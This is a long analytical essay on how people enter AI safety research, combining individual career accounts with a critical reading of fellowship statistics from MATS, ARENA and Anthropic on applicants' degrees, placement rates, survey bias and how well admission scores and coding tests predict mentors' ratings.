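A doctoral student with a background in statistics and causal inference described a different gap, in engineering, in *job diary* (2026). The student had spent three years mainly on probability and statistics, joined an AI safety reading group in the summer of 2024, and did a first alignment project a year later through MARS, a mentored programme. The student learned from that project how much the work depends on engineering, such as speeding up experiments and finding out why a run has crashed. By February 2026, three months before graduating, the student had been through several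 rounds of rejections. In the diary, the student asks what advantage a statistician has over a computer science graduate in a job that is mostly engineering. The Timaeus researcher did not face this question because he had spent years working at start-ups.

Joseph Bloom, who worked with Bailey, has a double degree in computational biology and statistics from the University of Melbourne. His statistics would have helped with the analysis, but he also had to learn how transformers work, which a biology degree doesn't cover. He did part of his training at MATS under Nanda. He also wrote SAE Lens and maintained TransformerLens, two software packages for studying the internals of language models. Potential employers could read and try the code. He now leads the model transparency team at the AI Security Institute.

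### From an undergraduate degree to a fellowship

Cody Rushing was studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin when he joined MATS, which paid him a stipend. He worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research on controlling models that may be misaligned. He planned to continue that research into the autumn, and MATS now lists him under Redwood. Redwood already knew which questions it wanted to answer, so he didn't need a doctoral student's practice at finding them.

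*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) shows how much work can go into getting a fellowship. The applicant had already published a paper on another subject after a research placement in the first year of university, and had spent a summer testing an insurance company's AI systems for weaknesses. Applying to seven research programmes took about 60 hours of unpaid work. SPAR, a part-time programme, at first rejected the applicant because of a misunderstanding, although two of its mentors had wanted to accept them. The MATS application took 22 hours and ended without an offer, despite a perfect score on the coding test. Two full-time fellowships, Astra and ERA, made offers. The applicant accepted Astra's, although the interview for it had seemed to go badly.

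Another undergraduate had done some machine-learning research and read many papers on safety, but every fellowship application had failed. The student asked for advice in *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*. One reply suggested building skills outside the field and applying again later. Another said nobody could give much advice without knowing which programmes had rejected the student and at what stage.

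### Four years of trying

Richard Möhn finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. He did his first alignment work as a research student in 2016, running a set of experiments on interrupting AI systems while they learn by trial and error. Over the next two years he supported himself with part-time work and wrote software that he hoped would impress research organisations. One of them, Ought, didn't hire him, but he improved one of its programs anyway. Paul Christiano, the theorist behind *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he paid his own social insurance.

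When the money ran out, he applied to two funds, including the one that later supported Bailey, and both turned him down. In March 2020 he announced in *I'm leaving AI alignment* that he was giving up. He thought he knew more than most young alignment researchers about making software, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research. His results weren't good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and he hadn't built relationships with people who could vouch for him to the funds. He also admitted to wasting time, which he got under control only at the beginning of 2020.

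At first he thought his biggest mistake was chasing results and jobs from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning. Nine months later he added that doing projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area, because he had started from scratch each time he changed subject.

The Timaeus research lead gives almost the opposite advice. He thinks spending three to six months on study alone is usually inefficient, and that people should start a project and learn what it requires. Bailey's experience partly supports both men. His months of study got him into MATS, but he had planned to learn more maths first than he needed. The two men also had different backgrounds. Someone with a doctorate and two years in start-ups can begin a project and fill gaps in their knowledge as they appear, which is harder for someone who, like Möhn, has to learn the basics of machine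 learning three times.

### Why success stories mislead

Looking back on his first year, Bailey says that his willingness to ask whether his plans were wrong saved him. He may be right, but Möhn also examined his mistakes carefully. Both men had a bachelor's degree in computer science, wrote good software, were weak in mathematics, lived far from the main research centres and won some funding.

Their circumstances also differed. Bailey could move to London, whereas Möhn, for family reasons, wouldn't leave Kagoshima. Bailey also started later. MATS didn't exist when Möhn left the field, and the British government set up its task force three years after that. With only two cases, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most, or whether Bailey was just better at the work.

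Reading only the accounts of people who succeeded leads to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from those who made it through a selection while overlooking those who didn't. Suppose 100 engineers try to enter the field and 80 keep applying after their first rejection. Ten of those 80 get jobs, and none of the 20 who stopped do. All ten can truthfully say that persistence was essential, but 70 others also persisted and didn't get jobs.

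MATS has trained more than 527 researchers and quotes 13 of them on its website. It chose people who were happy with the programme and had interesting jobs afterwards. One of them, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, had no academic background and went on to help METR evaluate GPT-4 before its release. His career shows that someone without a degree can do this work, but we can't use it to estimate how likely others without a degree are to succeed.

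People who fail to enter the field sometimes have stronger qualifications than those who succeed. In *Feedback request*, a former data scientist and machine-learning engineer reports more than three years of rejections from alignment and safety organisations, generally without an explanation. This applicant looked more qualified than Bailey, who had no machine-learning experience when he started. Accounts of failure are a skewed sample too, since most people who give up probably don't write about it. Those who do can only guess why employers rejected them.

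Bailey wrote about his mistakes partly to correct for this bias, so that readers whose plans had gone wrong would see that his had too. His rule was to leave the field if he couldn't get a job and had failed twice to get funding. By the funding part of that rule, Möhn left at about the right time.

### Who can afford to try

Retraining at 75% of a contractor's pay is a modest pay cut, and someone with savings might manage on less. But a grant depends on the fund's finances as well as the applicant's merits. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure how much money it would have, and put on hold about 40% of the grants it considered good enough to fund. In a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant wrote that he had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and the fund apologised. Someone who has already resigned from a job may not be able to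 wait that long.

People who can't move have fewer paid options. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* lists 13 programmes. The ten in-person programmes all pay participants, but the three that run mainly online (SPAR, MARS and AI Safety Camp) do not. A programmer in Kagoshima could join a project from home but would need another income.

Bailey could accept a job in London because he was free to give up his flat and get rid of most of his belongings. Bloom also moved from Australia to Britain. Location can be an obstacle in policy work too. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former software developer in Canada who retrained in AI policy describes applying for jobs for a year without getting an interview, and blames this partly on how few jobs there were nearby. A reader of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) wished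 for more openings that don't require people to relocate for months at a time.

Visa requirements narrow the choice further. An engineer in Brisbane with no right to work in the US, the UK or Canada could apply to MATS but not to Anthropic's fellowship, and would need permission to work in Britain before taking a job like Bailey's.

Even people who are willing to travel may not be able to afford it. In early 2020, AI Safety Camp accepted Möhn for its session in Toronto and chose his research proposal for one of its teams. He began contributing to the project but couldn't find the money to support himself from March to May.

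## Who enters and where they go: surveys and programme records

Bailey entered the field and Möhn didn't, but two careers are too few to show which outcome is more common. The closest evidence comes from training programmes, which record who applied and whom they admitted. Some also ask those people later what they went on to do. These figures are easy to misread because each programme counts a different group, often in a different way.

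### Degrees of people in training

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. In MATS's report on its summer 2023 cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues describe much the same mix among the 60 fellows. Roughly four in five people in each group had no doctorate, so the fellowships that say they don't require one do admit many people without it.

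The actual share without a doctorate in summer 2023 was even higher, because Rocket and colleagues counted people under the degree they were working towards. Their PhD category made up 23% of the total, with 13% who had finished the degree and 10% who were still enrolled. A second-year doctoral student has some research experience but can't yet apply for a job that requires a doctorate.

Counting doctoral students together with PhD holders may also exaggerate how much the intake of ARENA, the engineering course, has changed. In ARENA's report on its fourth course, 13% of participants had a PhD as their highest degree. In the eighth, which ran in May and June 2026, 12 of 26 participants (46%) held or were pursuing one, and ARENA calls this its most academically senior cohort to date. But eight of those 12 were still doctoral students when they arrived, so at most four of the 26 (15%) had finished.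 The course attracted more people from universities, but the share with a completed doctorate may hardly have changed.

The rows marked † include degrees in progress.

| Group | Source | Bachelor's or below | Master's | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellows, summer 2023 † | Rocket and colleagues | 37% | 40% | 23% |
| MATS alumni, 2024 survey | MATS | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Fourth ARENA course | ARENA | 55% | 34% | 13% |
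| Eighth ARENA course † | ARENA | 23% | 31% | 46% |

### Degrees of people who apply

About 2,210 people completed applications for MATS's cohort 10, which ran in summer 2026, and the programme made about 120 offers. MATS's internal analysis, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, gives applicants' education for five cohorts.

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
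|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

Between cohorts 6 and 9, the doctoral share of applicants rose from 20% to 28%, while the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%. The pool also grew, so the number of applicants in the doctoral category rose from about 240 to about 360. MATS's written summary of the table describes the opposite, a pool "slowly trending toward less formally credentialed applicants", with more bachelor's degrees and fewer doctorates.

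The summary's account of doctorates may be based on the last row, where the doctoral share drops to 8%. But that row adds up to only 75%, and the table omits applicants with no recorded degree, about 550 people in cohort 10. The true share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them had a doctorate, to 33%, if all of them did, which would be higher than in any earlier cohort. MATS also changed its application process for that round, and one changed question on a form could account for the whole drop, so the figure can't support any claim about a trend.

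In summer 2023, 23% of MATS fellows were in the doctoral category, compared with 20% of applicants for cohort 6. This three-point gap is not evidence that MATS prefers applicants in that category, because the figures come from different cohorts and the two sources may have classified current students differently.

### Fields and previous jobs

A person's degree level gives little information about what they studied or did for a living. Few programmes publish those details, but ARENA does. The table compares its eighth course with its sixth, which ARENA says ran in September 2025 with 27 participants.

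| Occupation on arrival | Sixth course (2025) | Eighth course (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 6 | 1 |
| Data scientist | 3 | not listed |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | 1 | 1 |
| Undergraduate or master's student | 7 | 2 |
| Doctoral student (2025 figure includes recent graduates) | 4 | 8 |
| Already working in AI safety | 1 | 8 |
| Other | 5 | 6 |

Within nine months, the largest groups changed from students and software engineers to doctoral students and people already in the field. Each set of figures comes from a single course of fewer than 30 people, whom the organisers selected, so this is weak evidence about who wants to enter. The labels also don't show people's histories. In 2026, only one participant was working as a software engineer, but four had more than a year's professional experience as one. The eight in AI safety included independent researchers and people who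 had just finished another fellowship, and not all eight had jobs.

The participants varied widely in both years. The 2025 course had an 18-year-old university student and a 53-year-old who had worked in software, management consulting and academia. The 2026 course had specialists in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Anthropic likewise says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and other quantitative subjects. It doesn't say how many of its 200 or so fellows came from each subject, so nearly all of them could have studied computer science.

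The particle physicist on a five-week course has not entered the field yet either. Most of ARENA's participants were still looking for a job when they left.

### Researchers already in the field

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who do research on AI safety or ethics. Of these, 44% had a PhD and another 24% were doing one. The combined share, 68%, is about three times that among MATS fellows.

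The way Bo and colleagues recruited is a simpler explanation for the high share of doctorates among their respondents than the idea that fellows without doctorates fail to find work or go back to university. They recruited mainly through the attendees of an academic conference, and contacted those with at least one published paper or a senior position. Seven in ten respondents worked or studied in universities. Only seven of the 93 worked in industry, and two described their role as engineering. Technical research was the main area for 32, while the rest worked on policy, philosophy or the social sciences. This sample suits the survey's purpose, which was to learn what such researchers think of studies with human subjects, but it would miss most of the engineers who run experiments at Anthropic or METR. Seniority doesn't explain the high share of doctorates, since a third of the respondents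 had two years' experience or less.

Universities produce a lot of the research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each one among its authors' institutions. A paper with three university authors and one company author would count as about three-quarters of an academic paper. Among the institutions covered, academics received credit for 438 papers and companies for 255. The academic share was therefore 63%, compared with 71% for all generative AI research. Companies had a larger share of safety research than of generative AI research overall, and their safety papers were concentrated in testing, evaluation and alignment.

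Counting papers also favours academics, because doctoral students usually have to publish to graduate, while an engineer can spend two years building a company's test systems without being named on a paper.

There is no membership list of alignment researchers to sample at random, so every survey depends on whom it happens to reach. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers on topics from demographics to personality. That is a large number for a field with about 620 full-time technical staff in the September 2025 count, but those who answered may differ from those who didn't.

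### Which alumni the 80% covers

In its autumn 2025 call for applications, MATS said that about 80% of alumni "who graduated before 2025" work in AI safety or security. In the next call, which closed in January 2026, MATS left out the graduation date and said that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". MATS did not explain in either call how it arrived at the figure.

The 80% figure for alumni from before 2025 reflects careers, because they had had at least nine months to find work. The same measure would be less informative about recent fellows. Of the 98 researchers in the cohort before the autumn 2025 call, 75 were going on to a paid six-month extension. If the extension counted as work in AI safety, 77% of that cohort would count as working in the field even if none of them had found a job.

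"Working in AI safety" can also cover very different positions. In MATS's report on its 2024 extension, 18 fellows answered questions roughly five months after the extension ended. Eleven (61%) were working on AI safety full-time and another four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, so the rate is 61% or 83%, depending on whether those four count.

Few of those 18 people had what most applicants would call a job in the field. Six were doing independent research, four were taking a PhD, and one had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research. The report says in one place that 6% (one person) worked at technical safety organisations and in another that about 17% (three people) had found work at established organisations. Three had no paid position.

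Their plans had been different in an earlier survey, taken at the end of the extension. Almost all of the 16 who answered hoped to join an existing safety organisation, as a first or second choice. Most worried that they lacked the technical experience for the roles they wanted, and some said that top laboratories ask for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier laboratory and did so. One fellow joined such a company, but in a technical job outside safety. Plans for a doctorate worked out more often.

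These results date from December 2024, and hiring has changed since then. In autumn 2025, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and a government institute. Its list of employers ends with "and more", so readers can't tell from it how many alumni went to the laboratories.

### The people who don't answer

The extension had 36 fellows, and 18 of them didn't answer the later questions. MATS reports that 17% of respondents, or 3 people, were out of work. If all 18 non-respondents had found work, the unemployment rate for the whole group was 3 in 36, or 8%. If none of them had, it was 21 in 36, or 58%. The share working full-time on safety could similarly have been anywhere from 31% to 81%.

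The extremes are unlikely, but alumni who don't reply probably work in the field less often than those who do, because someone who has just joined a well-known laboratory has more reason to reply to her old programme than someone who has spent five months being rejected. Suppose that 200 of a programme's 300 alumni work in the field, and that half of them answer a survey, compared with a quarter of the other 100. The programme would receive 100 answers from people in the field and 25 from people outside it. It would report that 80% work in the field, although the true figure is 67%.

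A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, roughly a quarter of the 450 or so people the programme had trained by then. MATS warns that the sample is "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and treats the results as an upper bound.

Some of the results are implausibly high, even as upper bounds. Among the 106 respondents whom MATS could assign to a recent cohort, its table puts about 95% at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier laboratories. The laboratory figure is 100% for the most recent group, the fellows on the extension after the summer 2025 programme, although most of them can only just have started the extension at the time. The written summary of the same table gives the share of respondents working at safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more. Perhaps MATS's analysts combined current jobs with something else, such as mentors'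 employers or respondents' hoped-for employers. These placement figures are best left out of any argument until MATS explains the columns.

### Publication rates

Most of the available publication rates come from what alumni told the programme, although papers are easier to check than careers. The rates also depend on how long ago people finished. In the 2025 survey, 56 of the 73 respondents from cohorts 4 to 7 (77%) reported at least one publication since MATS, and 29 (40%) reported a paper at a top conference. Only 12 of the 33 respondents from cohort 8 had published anything, but they had only just finished the main programme, if they had finished it at all, so this doesn't suggest that later fellows are worse at research. The analysts treated blank answers as "no", which lowers the rates, while the self-selected sample raises them.

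The definition of a publication also varies. About 75% of the fellows on the 2024 extension published their results as a paper, a forum post or a collection of code. MATS gives two different figures for how many had peer-reviewed papers. In its summary, it says that 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 15 people. Further down, it says that 57% of the whole cohort had a peer-reviewed paper, which would be about 21.

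Anthropic's publication rate of over 65%, for more than 200 fellows, counts work from the fellowship itself. The rate for MATS's extension is higher, at 75%, but it covers people who had already spent ten weeks on their projects and been selected to continue them. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% of MATS fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

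### Fellows whom Anthropic hired

Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. This figure avoids several of the problems with surveys, because the company knows whom it employs without relying on replies, and a full-time job at one employer is easy to define. If nearly all of its 200 or more fellows have finished, that is about 70 people.

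Anthropic had earlier given a figure of over 40% for its first cohort. The apparent decline is hard to interpret because Anthropic had planned a first cohort of only 10 to 15 fellows. If there were 15, "over 40%" means at least seven people, and the figure would have been 33% if two of them had gone elsewhere. Later cohorts were much larger, so Anthropic had to hire far more people to keep the rate close to its earlier level. The first cohort was probably different as well, since Anthropic aimed the pilot at mid-career technical professionals.

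A low rate wouldn't necessarily mean that fellows had done badly. Some may have preferred a university or a nonprofit, and Anthropic says it has helped many more to work on safety at other organisations, though it doesn't give a number. The rate also depends on how many people the company wants to hire, and could fall to zero during a hiring freeze.

Four months of supervised research also let Anthropic assess potential hires for much longer than an interview would. This helps to explain why the rate is high, and why it is a poor guide to fellowships whose organisers don't have jobs to offer.

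### Who would have entered anyway

Suppose that MATS's 80% is exactly right. It still doesn't tell a prospective applicant how much the programme would improve her chances, because some fellows would have found work in the field without it. The programme's effect is the difference between two rates for the same people:

effect = share who enter after the programme − share who would have entered without it

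Nobody can observe the second share, because there is no way to see what the same fellows would have done without the programme. Suppose 60% of the people MATS admits would have entered AI safety anyway, a figure invented for illustration. Out of 100 fellows, 80 now work in the field, so the programme has added 20 percentage points. The gain would be 40 points if the invented figure were 40%, and only five if it were 75%. MATS could advertise the same 80% in all three cases.

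The unobserved share is probably well above zero, because programmes choose people who are likely to succeed, and some choose them for wanting to enter the field. ARENA lists as a primary criterion how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development. When its graduates later apply for safety jobs, that is partly a result of whom the organisers selected. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for its 2024 extension, partly based on their mentors' endorsements and on whether they had already persuaded an outside funder to support their research.

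At the end of ARENA's eighth course, which lasted five weeks, six of the 26 participants (23%) had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment that would start within four months. ARENA reports that all six had their offers before the course began, so the 23% doesn't show that the course got anyone hired, though it may have made them better at those jobs. Another six participants were in hiring processes, and ARENA attributes two of these to the participants' being at the course and its shared office in London.

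Programmes have asked participants what they would have done otherwise. Rocket and colleagues put this question to the MATS fellows of summer 2023, who could choose several answers. Half said they might have done research on their own, 46% might have studied independently, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Thirteen would probably have done research with a mentor even without MATS. Many of them were already moving towards the field, though someone who studies alone for a summer may give up in the autumn. In an optional survey of seventeen fellows, nine said they would have spent the summer somewhat less usefully without MATS, and eight said much less usefully. People who have just enjoyed a programme, and given up a summer for it, may overstate its effect.

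In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. In its summary, MATS claims that alumni name skills less often than connections and CVs, but skills came first. One fellow on the 2024 extension told MATS that getting hired "probably only happened because of MATS". That may well be right, but someone who got a job through a friend's introduction at MATS can't know whether they would have met another friend who could introduce them at a different programme.

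A better comparison would use people the programme nearly admitted. MATS, for example, could check how many of the 14 fellows it turned down for the 2024 extension were working in the field a year later. If 60% were, the extension's effect would look much smaller than its placement rate. This comparison would still overstate the programme's effect, because the fellows it accepted already had stronger endorsements or more funding.

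Drawing lots would remove that difference. A programme could admit its strongest applicants as usual, fill the remaining places at random from a group it considers equally good, and ask everyone in that group the same questions two years later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80%, it would need about 80 people admitted by lot and 80 turned down, and nearly all of them would have to answer. MATS makes about 120 offers per cohort, so it could reach that number in two cohorts by filling 40 places this way in each. The result would apply to borderline applicants, who may gain more or less from a fellowship than the strongest ones do.

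Even a lottery would measure only what happens to individuals. In its report on the extension, MATS mentions a gap between the number of safety positions and the number of researchers who want them. If an employer fills its only opening with a MATS fellow, another applicant misses out on that job. A programme could therefore raise its fellows' chances of being hired by 20 percentage points and still add far fewer than 20 researchers per hundred fellows to the field. The field would gain more if the fellows were better at the work than the people they displaced, or if they started organisations that created jobs. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded a start-up in AI safety or security, though that figure has no comparison group either.

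## What predicts admission and good work in a fellowship

Programmes have to guess who will do good research from a form, a few tests and perhaps an interview. The best evidence on how well they guess is MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of applications, test scores and mentors' ratings. The figures on applicants' degrees came from the same set. It is unsigned and reads like a working document for planning the next round of admissions. Its technical notes mention a CLAUDE.md file, where users of Anthropic's coding agent keep instructions, so an AI agent probably did much of the work. MATS doesn't seem to have confirmed the findings in public, although its *Summer 2026* programme page gives the same numbers of fellows and mentors. The written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables beside them, in which case the tables are more reliable.

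### How MATS chose its fellows for summer 2026

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied. A language model first removed the applications that clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. Language models then scored each applicant's materials against written criteria. MATS says about 600 applicants reached the last stage, but its table lists 804. The smaller figure may cover only empirical research, for which the table lists 638.

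At the last stage, people applied to particular streams, which are small research groups led by one or more mentors. The mentors reviewed the applications, often with an interview or a work test, and ranked the people they were willing to take. They ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list. In empirical research, 107 of 1,683 applicants got an offer, or about 6%. More people failed at the second stage than at any other. It removed 1,187, and for empirical applicants the result depended mainly on a composite score:

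composite = 0.50 × *m* × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

technical = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

The multiplier *m* is 1.0 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the streams she chose, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. MATS's composites run from 0 to 4, but the formula is easier to follow with invented scores out of ten.

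| Applicant | Research | Machine learning | Software | Mathematics | Soft skills | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist, research distant | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Physicist, research adjacent | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Machine-learning graduate, research direct | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |

The physicist's technical score is 0.50 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.20 × 9 = 5.3. If her research counts as distant, her composite is 0.50 × 0.60 × 9 + 0.35 × 5.3 + 0.15 × 7 = 5.6, and the graduate scores higher. If it counts as adjacent, her composite rises by 1.1 points and she scores higher than he does. Raising her machine learning score from 4 to a perfect 10 would add slightly less, because machine learning makes up only 17.5% of the total (0.35 × 0.50).

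### How well the formula matched the mentors' choices

Analysts often judge a score like this by its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom the mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a score that always placed ranked applicants above unranked ones would give 1.

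MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the score across all empirical applicants. That figure is inflated because mentors couldn't rank people whom the score had already eliminated. Among those who reached the last stage, the AUC was 0.68, which means the score would put the right person first in about two pairs out of three.

MATS set the weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculates the weights that would best have predicted the mentors' choices: 57% for research, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software, 5% for soft skills and nothing for machine learning. With these weights, the physicist would score slightly higher than the graduate even if her research counted as distant. But the new weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, in a sample with just 65 ranked applicants, and weights fitted to one group usually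 predict less well for the next.

The zero for machine learning doesn't mean fellows can do without it, because everyone in the comparison had already reached the last stage, mostly through a filter that rewarded machine learning. People who are good at machine learning are also often good at software. The average also hides differences between mentors. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that mentors in interpretability streams valued research and mathematics most, while those in control and oversight streams valued software and soft skills. Mentors in a group of streams doing more foundational work did value machine learning.

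MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that applicants with the lowest composite scores at the last stage "essentially never get ranked", and proposes a cut-off at around the 30th to 40th percentile. But in the table on the same page, mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next tenth and 30% of the third. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 applicants they ranked.

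Some low scorers reached the last stage by another route. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that MATS added 133 applicants because a language model had recommended them for particular streams. Mentors ranked 22 of them.

People who had applied before did better than first-timers. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15% of returning applicants and 6% of first-time applicants. Among empirical applicants at the last stage, the gap was 26% to 15%, even though both groups had almost the same average composite score. This is mildly encouraging for people MATS has turned down, and MATS says that earlier applications don't count against anyone. But people who came close the first time are probably the most likely to reapply, so the gap doesn't show how much another year of preparation helps.

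### The coding test

The clearest difference between what predicted admission and what predicted good work was in scores on a coding test. The test was a standard programming assessment from a company called CodeSignal, which MATS used in the three cohorts before summer 2026. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission and with mentors' ratings of fellows' work. The last column of the table comes from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* and covers the coding score together with the rest of the application.

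| Cohort | AUC of coding score for admission | Correlation of coding score with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings explained by all application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 (499 applicants) | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% |
| 8 | 0.70 (894 applicants) | −0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% |
| 9 | 0.78 (924 applicants) | +0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that mentors' ratings put fellows in the same order as their test scores did, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. Applicants with high scores were more likely to be admitted, but mentors didn't rate them any higher afterwards. Some of the link between scores and admission may be artificial, because the analysis gives a zero to applicants caught cheating, and reviewers had reason to reject them for the cheating itself.

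Each cohort is too small to prove much alone. For the cohort of 57 fellows, the correlation of −0.11 has a 95% range of about −0.36 to +0.16. Across all 198 fellows, the average correlation is about −0.09, with a range of roughly −0.23 to +0.05, so a strong positive link is very unlikely among the people MATS admitted. In its analysis, MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

Two smaller results are more favorable to coding tests. In summer 2026, MATS used a new test and advanced 14 people who had missed the composite threshold but scored in the top tenth on coding. Mentors ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage, though with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 61%. The analysis counts this as a clear success because mentors ranked none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest composites, but those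 entrants had an average composite of only 0.06 out of 4, so they were easy to outperform. Over the whole group, the new test had an AUC of only 0.61, and MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that it added almost nothing to the composite.

The other result comes from a five-hour engineering test that people outside MATS designed for a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares MATS's own scores with the results of the 87 people who finished the test. The coding score had a correlation of 0.15 with those results and the composite had a correlation of 0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. The coding test may measure a narrow engineering skill that counts for little in a mentor's rating, but we can't settle that with data from 87 people who had all passed several rounds of selection.

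### Why a useful test can look useless

The organisers of a student fellowship at Yale ran into the same puzzle some years earlier. They scored applicants at interview, admitted those with the best scores, and later looked at how involved each fellow became in the student group, from attending discussions to becoming its president. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports no correlation between fellows' interview scores and their later involvement. The fellowship was an introductory course on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, so these results don't measure research ability.

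A commenter objected that height has little to do with pay among professional basketball players either, and yet teams aren't wrong to hire tall people. Nearly all the players are tall, so height can't explain much of the difference between them. Statisticians call this range restriction. It weakens a correlation by a predictable amount if a programme admits people on the test score alone:

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

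Here *r* is the correlation among all applicants, *r*′ is the correlation among those admitted, and *u* is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. A programme that admits the top tenth has a *u* of about 0.41. If the correlation is 0.30 among applicants, it will be about 0.13 among fellows, and the programme would need more than 450 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

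A second effect can turn the correlation negative. Suppose a programme admits anyone whose marks for coding and research total at least 14 out of 20. Someone with 5 for coding needs at least 9 for research, but someone with 9 for coding needs only 5. Among the fellows, the weaker coders will tend to be better researchers, even if the two skills are unrelated among applicants.

MATS's data suggest this happened. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings from their mentors for commitment to the programme's aims, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Programming is unlikely to make people care less about AI safety, so reviewers probably admitted some weaker coders because they were clearly committed.

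If the coding test is moderately useful, narrowing alone can't explain the coding result, but narrowing and compensation together could. MATS never admitted people on the coding score alone, so the narrowing should be milder than in the example. Even the full narrowing would only reduce a correlation of 0.30 to 0.13, which is above the top of the range for the three cohorts. The data give MATS good reason not to use coding scores to choose between people it would otherwise admit. They can't show what would happen if MATS admitted people who can barely program, because it has rarely done so.

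The Yale organisers had a partial answer to the commenter. In their spring rounds they had admitted most of the 22 people they interviewed, so the range of scores hadn't narrowed much. But the groups were too small to give precise estimates. For spring 2020, the 95% range for the correlation ran from −0.67 to +0.66, which is consistent with interviews that predicted well or that favoured the wrong people. The organisers accepted that they couldn't rule out a link. They stopped selecting on the scores because interviewing took a lot of time and could introduce bias, and they hadn't seen a correlation above 0.10 in four cohorts.

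The organisers could have learned little by following up rejected applicants. They knew of only about three who had become involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. Since the fellowship is meant to get people involved, comparing fellows with rejected applicants also couldn't have separated the effect of the course from the predictive value of the scores. That autumn the organisers admitted everyone they interviewed, which avoids both problems because low and high scorers then take the same course. MATS couldn't do this with 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, but it could admit a few people with strong research records regardless of their coding scores.

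### What the mentors' ratings measure

All of this assumes that mentors' ratings accurately measure fellows' work. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the programme's aims. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that a single combined score accounts for between 60% and 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort, compared with about 25% if the four were unrelated.

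MATS's analysis attributes this to the halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow rates her higher on everything. That is plausible, but a fellow who knows more about the subject may also run better experiments, which would produce the same figures. Separate ratings of the same fellow by two mentors could help distinguish these explanations. If the halo effect were the main cause, one mentor's rating of a fellow's knowledge would agree more closely with his own rating of her execution than with the other mentor's rating of her knowledge. Some fellows received more than one evaluation, but the analysis averages them.

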